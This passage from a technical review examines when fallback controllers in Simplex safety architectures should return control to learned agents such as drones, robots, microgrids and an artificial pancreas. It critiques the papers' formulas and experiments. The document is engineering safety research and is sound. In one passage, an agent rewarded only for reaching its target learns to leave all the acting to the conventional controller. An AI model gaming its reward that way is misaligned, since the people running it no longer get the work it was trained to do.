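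Another simulation used F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. Here the learned component was the fallback controller, which consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. The required minimum was 1,500 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but cautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex reduced this minimum to 1,600 feet, which let the aircraft fly straighter courses. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by circling as if on a roundabout, which nobody had programmed them to do.

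### Barrier certificates in a microgrid

Predicting the plant's future at every step can take too long when the plant changes quickly. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues do most of the computation in advance. Their plant is a microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control the voltage from the solar panels. The fallback is a conventional voltage controller, and each controller issues a command every 3.2 milliseconds.

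The proof of safety rests on a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the fallback controller, h can never fall from a positive value to a negative one, so every state with a positive h is recoverable. Before accepting the agent's command u, the decision module estimates the value of h one time step η later with a Taylor expansion:

ĥ(x, u) = h + ḣ · η + ḧ · η²/2 + …

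Here ḣ and ḧ are the first and second time derivatives of h under the command u. The experiments used terms up to the fourth order. Cutting off the series causes an error. The engineers calculate in advance λ, the largest this error can be while the plant stays within its normal operating range. The fallback controller takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0, or if the plant could leave its operating range in the next step.

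For the return condition, Damare and colleagues use a simpler estimate. Control goes back to the agent when

h(x) ≥ m · η · |ḣ(x)|

and the plant is far enough inside its operating range to stay there for m steps. If h keeps changing at its present rate, it will remain non-negative for at least m steps. The engineer chooses m. Since the formula uses the size of ḣ and ignores its sign, it also delays handback while the plant is recovering quickly.

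The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. In tests with a dummy controller that kept raising it, the fallback controller took over at 0.4921 kilovolts on average, just below the limit of 0.4944 and about three time steps before a violation. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for ones in which a small disturbance to the network's input would make it behave unsafely, and found five. The network alone violated the voltage limit in all five cases, but the full system never did. The fallback controller returned control after an average of 8, 13 and 18 steps for m = 2, 3 and 4, all under 0.06 seconds.

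In the switching logic that Damare and colleagues define, the return condition can affect safety, although they call it a heuristic and argue that it doesn't. While the fallback controller is active, the decision module checks only the return condition, so the agent's first command after it regains control reaches the plant without going through the takeover test. That command may make h fall much faster than the rate used in the estimate. Applying the takeover test to the first command too would fix this. SOTER doesn't have this problem because φ_safer already allows for anything the agent could do.

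### Return rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs for learned controllers still base handback on the plant's state, but differ in how long they wait. The design in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) doesn't wait. In every control cycle, its switching logic calculates all the states the plant could reach by the end of the cycle under the agent's proposed command. If they are all in the recoverable region, the plant receives the command, even if the fallback controller was in charge in the previous cycle.

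The system also enlarges its known recoverable region as it runs. When the agent proposes a command that leads outside the region, the program tries to prove that the fallback controller could cope from there, and if it succeeds, it adds the new states. In a simulated race-car test, the agent needed fewer such proofs after the first lap. The disadvantage of immediate return appeared in a test with two connected water tanks. An advanced controller that always let in a lot of water filled them almost to the limit, and control then switched rapidly back and forth. (The controllers in these tests followed fixed or random rules instead of learned ones, but the method makes no distinction.)

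At the other extreme, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses a long minimum period of fallback control, or dwell time. Its robot, driven by a reinforcement-learning agent, must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. After a takeover, the fallback controller keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it needed in simulation to bring the robot back to the path. On a track with square corners, the fully trained agent alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. The combined system stayed within 0.708 metres but averaged 0.492 metres per second, barely faster than the fallback controller alone at 0.490. At that speed the robot covers about 6 metres during the dwell time, and the track's straight sides are only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so the agent had little chance to make a difference between corners.

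Nesti and colleagues' general architecture leaves the choice to the designer. They use hysteresis for their pendulum and also suggest blending, where the command passes gradually from one controller to the other.

The same basic scheme appears in plans for systems that contain foundation models, the large pretrained networks used in language and vision systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer that monitors a learned controller and switches to a verified one. In this design, the foundation models describe the surroundings and help with planning, but do not control the machine directly.

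### When the assumptions fail

The theorems hold only if the plant behaves as its model predicts. Black-Box Simplex can allow for disturbances up to a fixed size by checking every state they could lead to, but its guarantee holds only while the real disturbances stay within that size. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has worn brakes that slow it by only 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. The decision module returns control at 2 metres per second with the wall 4.75 metres away, and the agent accelerates for a second. The vehicle is then moving at 3 metres per second with 2.25 metres left, but it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2 metres per second.

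Simulations can also leave out situations that occur in use. The designers of the path tracker ran more than a million simulations of their fallback controller and concluded that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres from the path. In later tests with a deliberately undertrained agent, it strayed 0.936 metres, because the tests included sharper corners than the simulations had. The robot stayed within its 1-metre limit only because that limit was somewhat higher than the predicted maximum.

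The decision module also has to know the plant's state. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's position estimates are accurate within known bounds, and that all obstacles are stationary and known in advance. A bounded error is easy to handle because the module can require every state consistent with the measurements to pass the test. For example, if the vehicle's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, a reading of 5.05 metres is enough for handback at 2 metres per second. Mehmood and colleagues tested this method on seven robots whose positions and velocities were uncertain, and computing all the possible paths took about 1.5 milliseconds.

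An obstacle that the sensors miss altogether is much harder to allow for. The drone in Conrad and colleagues' simulations receives tracks for at most three of the ten other aircraft. A decision module with the same information could guarantee only that the drone will avoid those aircraft. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and partial observability also affect the descriptions that foundation models produce. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their output is uncertain. A decision module could then delay handback until the report becomes definite, which would protect the plant but make overrides longer.

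Late calculations do much more damage in SOTER than in Black-Box Simplex. During SOTER's 104-hour test, the fallback controllers averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had correctly signaled a takeover, but the computer did not run the fallback controller in time. If the two counts don't overlap, nearly a quarter of the necessary takeovers failed. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. Nesti and colleagues use one, and run the fallback controller and the safety monitor in a separate virtual machine so that the neural network's software cannot delay them.

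In Black-Box Simplex, a late check only postpones handback, because the plant continues with the stored sequence. But the delays could become long. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, with a new decision every two seconds. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each before the next decision was due. Maderbacher and colleagues' switching test took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and a proof that extends the recoverable region took up to a second. When there is no time for the proof, the fallback controller takes over and the program can finish the proof later.

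Finally, the fallback has to work every time. Maderbacher and colleagues stress that a Simplex system loses all safety guarantees if nobody has verified the fallback controller. Black-Box Simplex tolerates a faulty one, but the decision module and the machinery that carries out its commands must still work. If the fallback stops finding safe sequences, the plant stays safe but the agent never regains control. For example, each F-16's initial stored sequence has it fly in circles forever.

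### Safe but not useful

Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the limits the designer wrote down. An agent that keeps a drone hovering over its starting point violates no safety limit and never triggers a takeover. The transparency theorem doesn't exclude such an agent, since it requires only that commands be recoverable, not that they be useful. The theorem also cannot show how an agent behaves after handback, because under its conditions the agent never loses control.

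In the microgrid experiments, Damare and colleagues retrained the network while the fallback controller was in charge, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture. With m = 3 or 4, the retrained network behaved safely from all five starting states where it had failed before. With m = 2, the return condition held sooner, so there was less time for retraining, and the network still failed from some of those states. The voltage was safe at handback in every case, so with m = 2 the plant was ready before the network was.

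An agent with a memory can also stay safe but fail at its task. Mehmood and colleagues define the agent's command as a function of the plant's current state, which leaves out a recurrent network's memory. The safety theorem still holds because it allows any command. But if Conrad and colleagues' drone comes out of an override with the wrong direction in memory and the sky around it is clear, every command passes the check while the drone flies away from its destination.

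## Third view: test the agent before it acts again

A rover's network may steer back to the corner where it lost control and repeat its mistake, even if the rover has plenty of room at handback. The third view therefore requires evidence about the agent before handback. Engineers usually collect it in shadow mode, where the agent receives live observations and proposes commands while another controller drives. They can run the proposals through a simulator, or compare them with the actions of the person in control or with recordings of successful runs.

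### Simulating the agent and the plant

The idea goes back to the Neural Simplex Architecture of 2019, for which Phan and colleagues designed two return conditions. One is a rehearsal. The decision module copies the plant's current state s into a simulator and lets the agent control the simulated plant for T steps:

s′₀ = s

s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, π(s′ₖ))

Here f is the plant model and π(s′) is the agent's command in state s′. The module applies its takeover test to every simulated command, and control returns only if every command passes. The pendulum and artificial pancreas studies used T = 10.

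A rehearsal can return control much earlier than a rule that allows for anything the agent might do. At 2 metres per second, SOTER would return control only if the wall was at least 4.75 metres away. If the agent would brake at once, the rehearsal would return control at any distance above 1 metre, the vehicle's stopping distance.

The other condition returns control once the plant is more than a distance ε from every state in which the agent would trigger a takeover. The printed formula doesn't match this description:

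sup{d(s, s′) : the agent would trigger a takeover in s′} > ε

The supremum gives the distance to the farthest such state. A rover right in front of one obstacle would pass if another obstacle were on the far side of the field. The formula should use an infimum, which gives the distance to the nearest such state. The error seems to be only in the formula, because the rover study uses the smallest sensor reading, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle.

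In that study, control returns when this reading is at least

m · v_max · dt + d_safe + v_max²/(2a_max) + 0.01

The last three terms add up to the 0.41 metres of clearance that the rover needs to stay recoverable at full speed. The first term is the distance it covers in m steps at that speed. With m = 5, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the first term is 0.4 metres, so control returns to the agent at a clearance of 0.81 metres.

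If the network drives straight at the obstacle at full speed after handback, its first five commands leave clearances of 0.73, 0.65, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.41 metres. The sixth would leave 0.33 metres, so the fallback controller takes over again half a second after handback. The extra 0.4 metres guarantees the network that half second but does not show how the network will use it. The rover's return condition belongs to the second view, and only retraining makes the network less likely to repeat its mistake.

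Phan and colleagues claim that the choice of return condition doesn't affect safety. That claim depends on their requirement that the condition rule out an immediate takeover. Their switching rule, like the microgrid's, doesn't apply the takeover test to the agent's first command after handback.

Suppose the return condition were always true. The fallback controller takes over a rover moving at full speed, 0.45 metres from an obstacle, and brakes for one step. The rover slows to 0.64 metres per second, with 0.378 metres left. The network then regains control and accelerates back to full speed, which leaves 0.306 metres. The fallback controller takes over again, but it needs 0.2 metres to stop, so the rover stops about 0.11 metres from the obstacle, closer than its 0.2-metre safety distance allows.

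Both published conditions prevent this. The rehearsal does so by testing the command the agent would give next, which is enough if the agent always gives the same command in the same state. An agent that picks its commands partly at random could pass the rehearsal and then give a different command.

### Retraining in shadow mode

Retraining gives the network a chance to pass a rehearsal that it would otherwise fail every time. At each step of fallback control:

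1. The network proposes a command, and the training program adds some random noise to it.
2. A simulator calculates the state that this command would have led to.
3. The program scores the result. For the rover, a command that would trigger a takeover scores −20,000 and reaching the target scores 10,000. Any other command loses points in proportion to the remaining distance.
4. The program adds this example to a pool and updates the network, while the real plant follows the fallback controller.

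The network learns from its own rejected commands, not from the fallback controller's corrections. In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks both ways, using two reinforcement learning algorithms. After a million steps, the networks trained on the corrections still proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those penalized for their own rejected commands never proposed one.

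The rover study started 10,000 runs at random positions in a field of 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 of them and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without a fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Retraining updates | Runs in which the network triggered the takeover test | Runs that reached the target |
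|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Continuing the original training was far less effective, and 78 runs still triggered the test after three million additional updates. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on states near the takeover boundary, whereas the original training starts from random positions and spends much of its time elsewhere.

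The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the drop from 100 to 8 may not carry over to a new field. The drop also measures the effect of retraining, not of the return condition, since the study doesn't count how often the network lost control again soon after handback.

For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early. Insulin acts slowly, so the takeover test simulates the patient, with the pump off, until blood sugar stops falling. The fallback controller takes over if the lowest simulated value is below 4 millimoles per litre. Of 10,000 runs, 250 led to a takeover, all within the first 400. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. They attribute this to only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, since their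 rule updates the network at every step of fallback control.

The simulated patient behaved exactly as the model predicted, which a real patient would not do. Phan and colleagues mention that a controller may perform badly because its training model doesn't fit the patient. But the commands the controller learned from that model will pass a rehearsal that uses the same model. Suppose insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar twice as much as the model predicts. The rehearsal might predict a drop from 7.8 to 5.8 and return control, while the real value falls to 3.8, below the safe limit. The takeover test would also miss the danger, because it relies on the same model. Phan and colleagues leave errors in the plant model to future work.

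### Comparing the agent with a person

Some tasks, such as folding cloth, are very hard to simulate accurately. If the fallback is a person, the simplest rule is to let them decide when to hand back control. In *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous manipulation, the operator releases control once the system is back in a recoverable state. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues against leaving the decision to the operator, who would have to guess what the robot will do next.

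LazyDAgger decides when to return control by comparing the robot's proposed action with the person's. It builds on SafeDAgger, an earlier algorithm that trains a classifier to predict whether the two actions would differ by more than a set amount, and uses that prediction for both takeover and return. Once the person is in control, their action can be observed, so LazyDAgger doesn't need to predict the difference. It runs the robot's policy in the background, measures the gap between the two actions, and returns control when the gap falls below a threshold stricter than the one for takeover.

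Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The robot's policy stayed fixed and both algorithms used the same takeover rule, so the main difference was when control returned to the robot. The robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger and two of ten with SafeDAgger. Five of the SafeDAgger trials failed by running out of actions, because the person lost control before getting the cloth past the difficult stage. Waiting longer to return control added little work for the person, who performed 43 actions instead of 34, and control changed hands 21 times instead of 53. Ten trials per algorithm is a small sample, but this is fairly direct evidence that returning control too early can make a task fail.

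The gap between two actions is still a crude measure of whether the robot is ready. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a large gap may not matter while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can matter a great deal when the gripper is about to grasp something. The robot and the person might also pass an obstacle on opposite sides, and both could be correct.

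ThriftyDAgger therefore adds an estimate of the risk that the robot will fail. A neural network learns Q, the probability that the robot will reach its goal without help, discounted so that later success counts for less. Control returns when both

‖a_robot − a_person‖² < δ

1 − Q < β

The algorithm sets the threshold δ to the average gap in the states the person has visited, and the threshold β to the median risk in the states the robot has visited. The risk threshold for takeover is much higher than β. In the experiments, only the riskiest 1% of the robot's past states exceeded it.

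The discount makes a state far from the goal look riskier than a near one, even when the robot would succeed from both. If the robot is certain to reach its goal in k steps, Q equals γᵏ, where γ is slightly less than 1. A robot that always succeeded would therefore drop below the median risk only about halfway through its task, so a person who took over near the start might have to do half the task before the robot could have control back. Hoque and colleagues report long interventions, with about 44 human actions per training run against 13 for LazyDAgger, and attribute them to the strict return rule.

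In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, robots with human help succeeded in all 20 test runs under ThriftyDAgger, 17 under SafeDAgger and 11 under LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger's stricter gap threshold doesn't always lead to better results than SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger without its risk estimate succeeded in 18 of the 20 runs, so we can't tell much from this test about how much the estimate helps at handback. The estimate helped learning more clearly. The robot trained with it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 49 for the robot trained without it.

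### Comparing the agent with past successes

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the policy with recordings of successful runs instead of with the operator's current action. The robot has two arms and three cameras. Its policy predicts the next 100 commands at once, a little over three seconds of movement, and keeps predicting in the background while a person operates the arms.

The recordings come from the policy's own training data. For every moment in them, the system stores a numerical summary of the camera images together with the next 40 commands. To check the policy, it then does the following:

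1. It finds up to 16 stored moments whose images most resemble the current ones. All three cameras have to match, because the least similar view determines the score.
2. From these, it picks the three whose commands are closest to the policy's proposal, using the arm with the worse match.
3. It calculates two scores for the three moments: how similar the images are, and how far the commands differ from the proposal.
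4. It accepts the proposal if the images are similar enough and the difference in commands is small enough.

While the policy is in control, the system searches only the parts of the recordings that fit the current stage of the task. During an intervention, it searches the full recordings, since the person may have finished a stage or undone one.

Tang and Zhi set separate thresholds for takeover and return, using six successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. For each score, they chose a takeover threshold that would reject about 5% of the checks in these demonstrations and a return threshold that would reject about 30%. Control therefore returns only when the policy's proposal looks better supported than at many moments in a normal successful run.

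The system also needs two consecutive decisions in favour of either switch before making it. During an intervention it checks the policy 30 times a second, so two acceptances a thirtieth of a second apart are enough to return control. This filters out very brief fluctuations in the scores, but a policy that looks right for only a tenth of a second could still regain control.

Tang and Zhi tested the system on nine real tasks, including folding towels, packing boxes and putting a cable into a bag, and used the recorded interventions to retrain the policy. On the seven main tasks, the policy alone initially succeeded 30.9% of the time on average. After two rounds of retraining it reached 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when the operator decided when to switch. The operator also spent less time in control, 123 seconds per task instead of 180. Tang and Zhi suggest that people often hand back late,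 which fills the training data with situations the policy can already handle. The cloth trials showed that handing back too early also causes problems, so the best time may lie in between.

Those success rates depend on the retraining as well as on the return rule. A smaller experiment looked at the switches themselves. The robot had to open the lid of a box, and in ten runs somebody moved the box by 5 centimetres to make the grasp fail. Ten more runs had no disturbance. The comparison included LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, which uses a single threshold for how unfamiliar the situation looks:

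| Monitor | Necessary takeovers made | Due returns made | Returns that were correct | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without the command score | 90% | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 0% | No returns | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, waiting 5 steps | 80% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, waiting 30 steps | 80% | 75% | 12% | 90% |

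LazyDAgger never returned control because the policy's commands differed from the operator's throughout the recovery. Judging a robot by its agreement with a person has this weakness, although Tang and Zhi had to adapt LazyDAgger to a different kind of policy, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Without the command score, AutoIntervene often returned control at the wrong time, because the scene can look normal again before the policy proposes the right movement. Without the image score, it never detected that the box had moved.

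AutoIntervene's perfect result comes from ten disturbed runs of one task. A monitor that is right three times in four would get ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such experiments. The experiment also counted a return as correct if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid, whether or not the policy then opened the lid.

Another test points to a more basic weakness in the return check. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that the robot's grasp missed it, although the camera images hardly changed. The policy's proposals still resembled past successes, so the two scores alone detected only 30% of the failures. The full system detected the failure in all ten runs only because it also tracks progress through the recordings, and the robot had reached the end of them without finishing the task. The return check doesn't track progress, so it might accept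 the policy again before the operator had corrected anything. Tang and Zhi report only takeovers for this test.

### Letting the agent act

In shadow mode, the agent's proposals have no effect on what it sees next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, describe physical interaction as a closed loop, in which a robot's actions change both its surroundings and its later observations. Shadow mode breaks this loop. (For an agent with a memory, it also fills the memory with events that another controller caused.)

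Suppose a drone's policy proposes, every tenth of a second, to turn one degree further left than the pilot does. While the pilot is flying, the gap stays at one degree, and a monitor that allows two degrees accepts every proposal. After handback the errors add up, so within three seconds the drone is 30 degrees off course. Requiring more consecutive acceptances wouldn't prevent this, because every proposal passes. A rehearsal in an accurate enough simulator would reveal the drift, because the simulated drone follows the policy's commands.

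The remaining option is to let the agent act and see what happens. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use the term "shadow mode" for a training method in which the agent sometimes does have control. A neural network estimates the future reward from the agent's command and from the conventional controller's, and the agent gets control whenever its command has the higher estimate. The network learns only from executed commands.

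The simulated task is to reach a target in a square field, usually with an obstacle in it. The conventional controller always heads straight for the target and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. The agent learned to take over mainly behind the obstacle and to give control back after going round it. The combination did better than the conventional controller alone, although that controller still acted in more than 90% of steps. In another version, the agent decided whether it or the conventional controller should act. When it was rewarded only for reaching the target, it learned to leave everything to the conventional controller.

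Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, try to prevent this kind of dependence. Their system trains a robot by reinforcement learning and chooses among three controllers: the learned policy, one that steers the hand back to a demonstrated path, and one that carries out a programmed sequence of movements. A scheduler learns how much reward to expect from each, minus a penalty for using either of the last two. When a controller finishes its turn, the scheduler normally picks the one with the highest estimate, so control returns to the learned policy when its estimate is highest.

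If the scheduler relies on help early in training, however, it may never detect that the policy has improved. The system therefore runs regular probes, which are periods when the policy has control without automated help. The policy passes a probe if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The system lengthens the probes after several passes in a row and shortens them if the policy strays or a safety problem occurs. This test still penalises a policy that has found a different but good route, unless it finishes the task during the probe.

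As the policy's success on a ring-moving task rose from zero to 88%, its share of control grew from 36% to 91%. Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. Help of all kinds took up 56% of training. Most of it came from automated helpers, and people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. When Lin and colleagues replaced the scheduler's choices with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on folding a towel. Both versions kept the probes, so the experiment doesn't measure the probes' contribution.

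Other recent robot systems check the policy just after returning control to it. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images and text, takes over when a robot's policy gets stuck. To return control, it moves the robot until the target is visible and within reach, repeats the instruction for the current stage, and checks progress after the policy has taken a few new actions.

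The actions must be new because a policy that plans many commands at once may still have a queue of them from before the takeover. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that deletes this queue when a second model, Astra, takes control. Astra receives the policy's proposal and the camera images, and can correct the robot's movement or return control. The system then runs the policy again to get a new proposal before normal operation resumes. Without this step, a monitor could approve the policy's latest proposal while the robot carried out an old one.

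Whether such a trial is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure could do. A robot arm that drops a ring can usually try again, and in UniIntervene++ a person can stop the arm at any time. An artificial pancreas cannot remove an overdose once it has been delivered, so before letting the agent choose a dose, the decision module would have to make sure the patient could tolerate the largest dose the agent might give.

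## Fourth view: train the agent to work after an interruption

Simulation and shadow mode can keep an unprepared agent from regaining control, but they don't prepare it. Conrad and colleagues argue that training should prepare the agent, because a safe interruption does not guarantee a safe handback. They therefore interrupt their drone's network throughout training and give the network an input that shows when another controller has replaced its command.

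### Proposed and executed actions

The formal description separates the action that the network proposes from the action that the drone carries out. It extends the modified-action decision process of Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Let a_t be the turn that the network proposes at step t, and let m_t show who is in control: 0 for the network, or k for fallback controller number k. The drone then executes

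ā_t = a_t if m_t = 0

ā_t = a_t^(k) if m_t = k

where a_t^(k) is the fallback controller's command.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defined an interruption by the rule that starts it and the policy that applies while it lasts. Conrad and colleagues add a rule for ending it. The function ζ_k(H_t, ℓ) gives the probability that fallback controller k hands back control after ℓ steps, given the history H_t of observations and actions. For an override of exactly 20 steps, ζ is 0 until ℓ reaches 20 and then 1. In the experiments, this return condition depends on the elapsed time, the distance to other aircraft or a human operator's choice, but never on what is in the network's memory.

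### Pairs of flights

The agent needs a memory to do the task well. A network without one reached its destination in about 10% of flights with three other aircraft, while the recurrent network exceeded 75% at every stage of training before it moved on to the final stage, with ten.

Conrad and colleagues measure the effect of an override by simulating each flight twice with the same start, destination and random seed. The network controls the whole reference flight. In the interrupted flight, a fallback controller takes over after 10 or 14 seconds and steers for one or two seconds. The main experiment uses four fallback controllers and 500 pairs of flights for each setting. The most helpful controller knows the true positions of all the aircraft. An antagonistic one steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft, stopping just short of an immediate collision.

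The study reports two main rates. The post-handback collision rate is the share of pairs in which the interrupted flight ends in a collision after handback but the reference flight does not. The lost-success rate is the share in which only the reference flight reaches the destination. With two-second overrides, the lost-success rate was 30% for the antagonistic controller and 23% for a controller that held the drone's heading. The controller with full knowledge of the traffic caused the least harm.

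Both rates count only the pairs that changed for the worse, so they include some changes due to chance. Suppose a network succeeds in 80% of flights with or without an override, and the outcomes of the two flights in a pair are independent. The reference flight would then succeed and the interrupted one fail in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another 16%. The lost-success rate would be 16% even though the override did no harm on average. The difference in a rate between two settings is therefore more informative than the rate in either setting alone.

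### Transplanting the memory

An override changes both the drone's position and the network's memory, and either could cause the later failures. Conrad and colleagues first checked what the memory contains. They fitted linear formulas to estimate the drone's position and its distance to the nearest aircraft from the network's 64 memory values. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. Estimates of position scored 0.80 to 0.86, and estimates of distance scored 0.72. Estimates of what both quantities had been one second earlier scored 0.72 to 0.84.

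After an override the estimates got worse, especially for past quantities, which new observations cannot restore. The flights whose memory had deteriorated most also failed more often, with a lost-success rate of 54% in the worst quarter, compared with 39% in the best. The link remained after the analysis allowed for the drone's displacement, heading error and distance from the nearest aircraft. But the formulas are linear, so a low score may only mean that the network now stores the information in a different form.

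This correlation can't show that the memory causes the failures, so Conrad and colleagues also ran a transplant test. At the moment of handback, they copied the interrupted network's memory into the matching reference flight and left the drone's position, heading and current observation unchanged. The post-handback collision rate rose by 4.6%. They don't say whether this means percentage points, but under their definition of the rate it must, because a reference flight compared with itself scores zero and a relative increase from zero would be meaningless. The transplant therefore caused a collision in about one pair in 22.

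This is good evidence that a memory can do harm on its own, but it doesn't prove that the override damaged the memory. By the end of a two-second override, the two drones may be far apart. A memory that correctly described the interrupted drone's surroundings would then be wrong for the reference drone. Transplanting a memory from an uninterrupted flight that reached the same place as the interrupted one would help separate the two explanations. If those transplants caused as many collisions, the cause would be the mismatch rather than the interruption.

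### Why the disturbance lasts

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which keeps its longer-term information in a list of numbers called the cell. At each step it updates the cell by

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

where c̃_t is new content based on the latest observation. The network calculates the gates f_t and i_t, which lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. When Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and the reference network identical observations after handback, the content carried over from before accounted for most of the difference in their commands.

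When both networks received identical observations, the difference between their memories kept shrinking. It shrank much less in real closed-loop flights, where each network's commands affected what it observed next. Conrad and colleagues attribute this to feedback, in which the altered memory leads to a different turn, the turn leads to different observations, and those observations alter the memory again. For example, a network that has stored the wrong direction for its destination turns the wrong way, meets aircraft that the reference drone never comes near, and has to store their tracks.

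Some of the remaining difference is harmless, however, because two drones in different places should have different memories even if both networks work perfectly. The closed-loop result therefore fits the feedback explanation, but does not show how much of the remaining difference is error.

### Long overrides and simple remedies

In another experiment, Conrad and colleagues divided the override time in different ways:

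| Overrides | Total time overridden | Lost-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | About 30% |
| Two of 1 second | 2 seconds | 37% |
| One of 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 48% |
| Three of 1 second | 3 seconds | About 35% |

The longest single override predicts the harm better than the total time does. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the network's memory partly recovers whenever it flies the drone itself. But a long override also moves the drone further off course, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The 48% is surprisingly high. No controller in the main experiment caused more than 30% with a two-second override, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

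Clearing the memory at handback made collisions more frequent. It removes whatever the override put there, but also everything useful from before, such as the direction of the destination. Two milder remedies did not reliably help either. One froze the network's observations at their values from the start of the override, and the other blanked them out until handback. Both keep the fallback controller's manoeuvres out of the memory, but leave the network with no record of where those manoeuvres took the drone.

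### Showing the network that it was overridden

The standard network observes which turns the drone has made, but not who chose them. Conrad and colleagues add two inputs: the network's own last proposal, and a flag that is 1 if another controller replaced it and 0 otherwise. They tried three ways of connecting these inputs to the memory:

- The dual-feature network processes the new inputs and the ordinary observations separately, then feeds both into one shared memory.
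- The dual-memory network stores them in two separate memories and combines these only when it chooses a turn.
- The gated network uses the new inputs to rescale and shift each feature of the ordinary observations before it enters the memory, so it can learn to give some features less weight during an override.

All three trained with interruptions. Over the first two million of the five million training steps, the share of episodes with an override rose from zero to half. Each override began at a random time, lasted between half a second and two seconds, and used one of four fallback controllers.

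The training also needed a change to the learning rule. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used here, estimates for each action an advantage Â_t, which measures how much better things turned out than predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the network proposes a left turn into another aircraft, and the fallback controller turns right and saves the drone. The outcome is better than predicted, so ordinary PPO would make the left turn more likely. Conrad and colleagues therefore set the advantage to zero during an override:

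Ã_t = Â_t if m_t = 0, and 0 otherwise

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the same mask. Let g be 1 when another controller decides and 0 when the network does. The executed action then follows the policy

π̃ = g · π_fallback + (1 − g) · π

Training changes only π, so a step with g = 1 contributes nothing to the gradient. The disadvantage is that the network learns nothing about which action to choose in the situations where it needed help. A common solution, which that paper also mentions, is to train the network to imitate the fallback controller on those steps. (Phan and colleagues instead simulated each rejected command and penalised the network for it.)

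Conrad and colleagues still update the network's memory during the overridden steps, so when the network later chooses a good or bad turn, the training program can adjust how the network stored information during the override. The part of the system that predicts future reward also learns from the whole flight, including the overridden steps.

### How much the changes helped

| Test | Measure | Standard network | Networks with the new inputs |
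|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides | Collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
| Scheduled overrides | Lost successes | 23% | 7–14% |
| Overrides near other aircraft, random trigger | Lost successes | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | Lost successes | About 65% | 21–25% |

In the best case, collisions fell by about 74% and lost successes by 69%. The new networks also flew at least as well as the standard one when they were not interrupted.

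The standard network had received the same interruption training, but that alone had not made it reliable. The comparison shows the value of the new inputs and of the way they enter the memory, but not how much the interruption training contributed, because every network received it.

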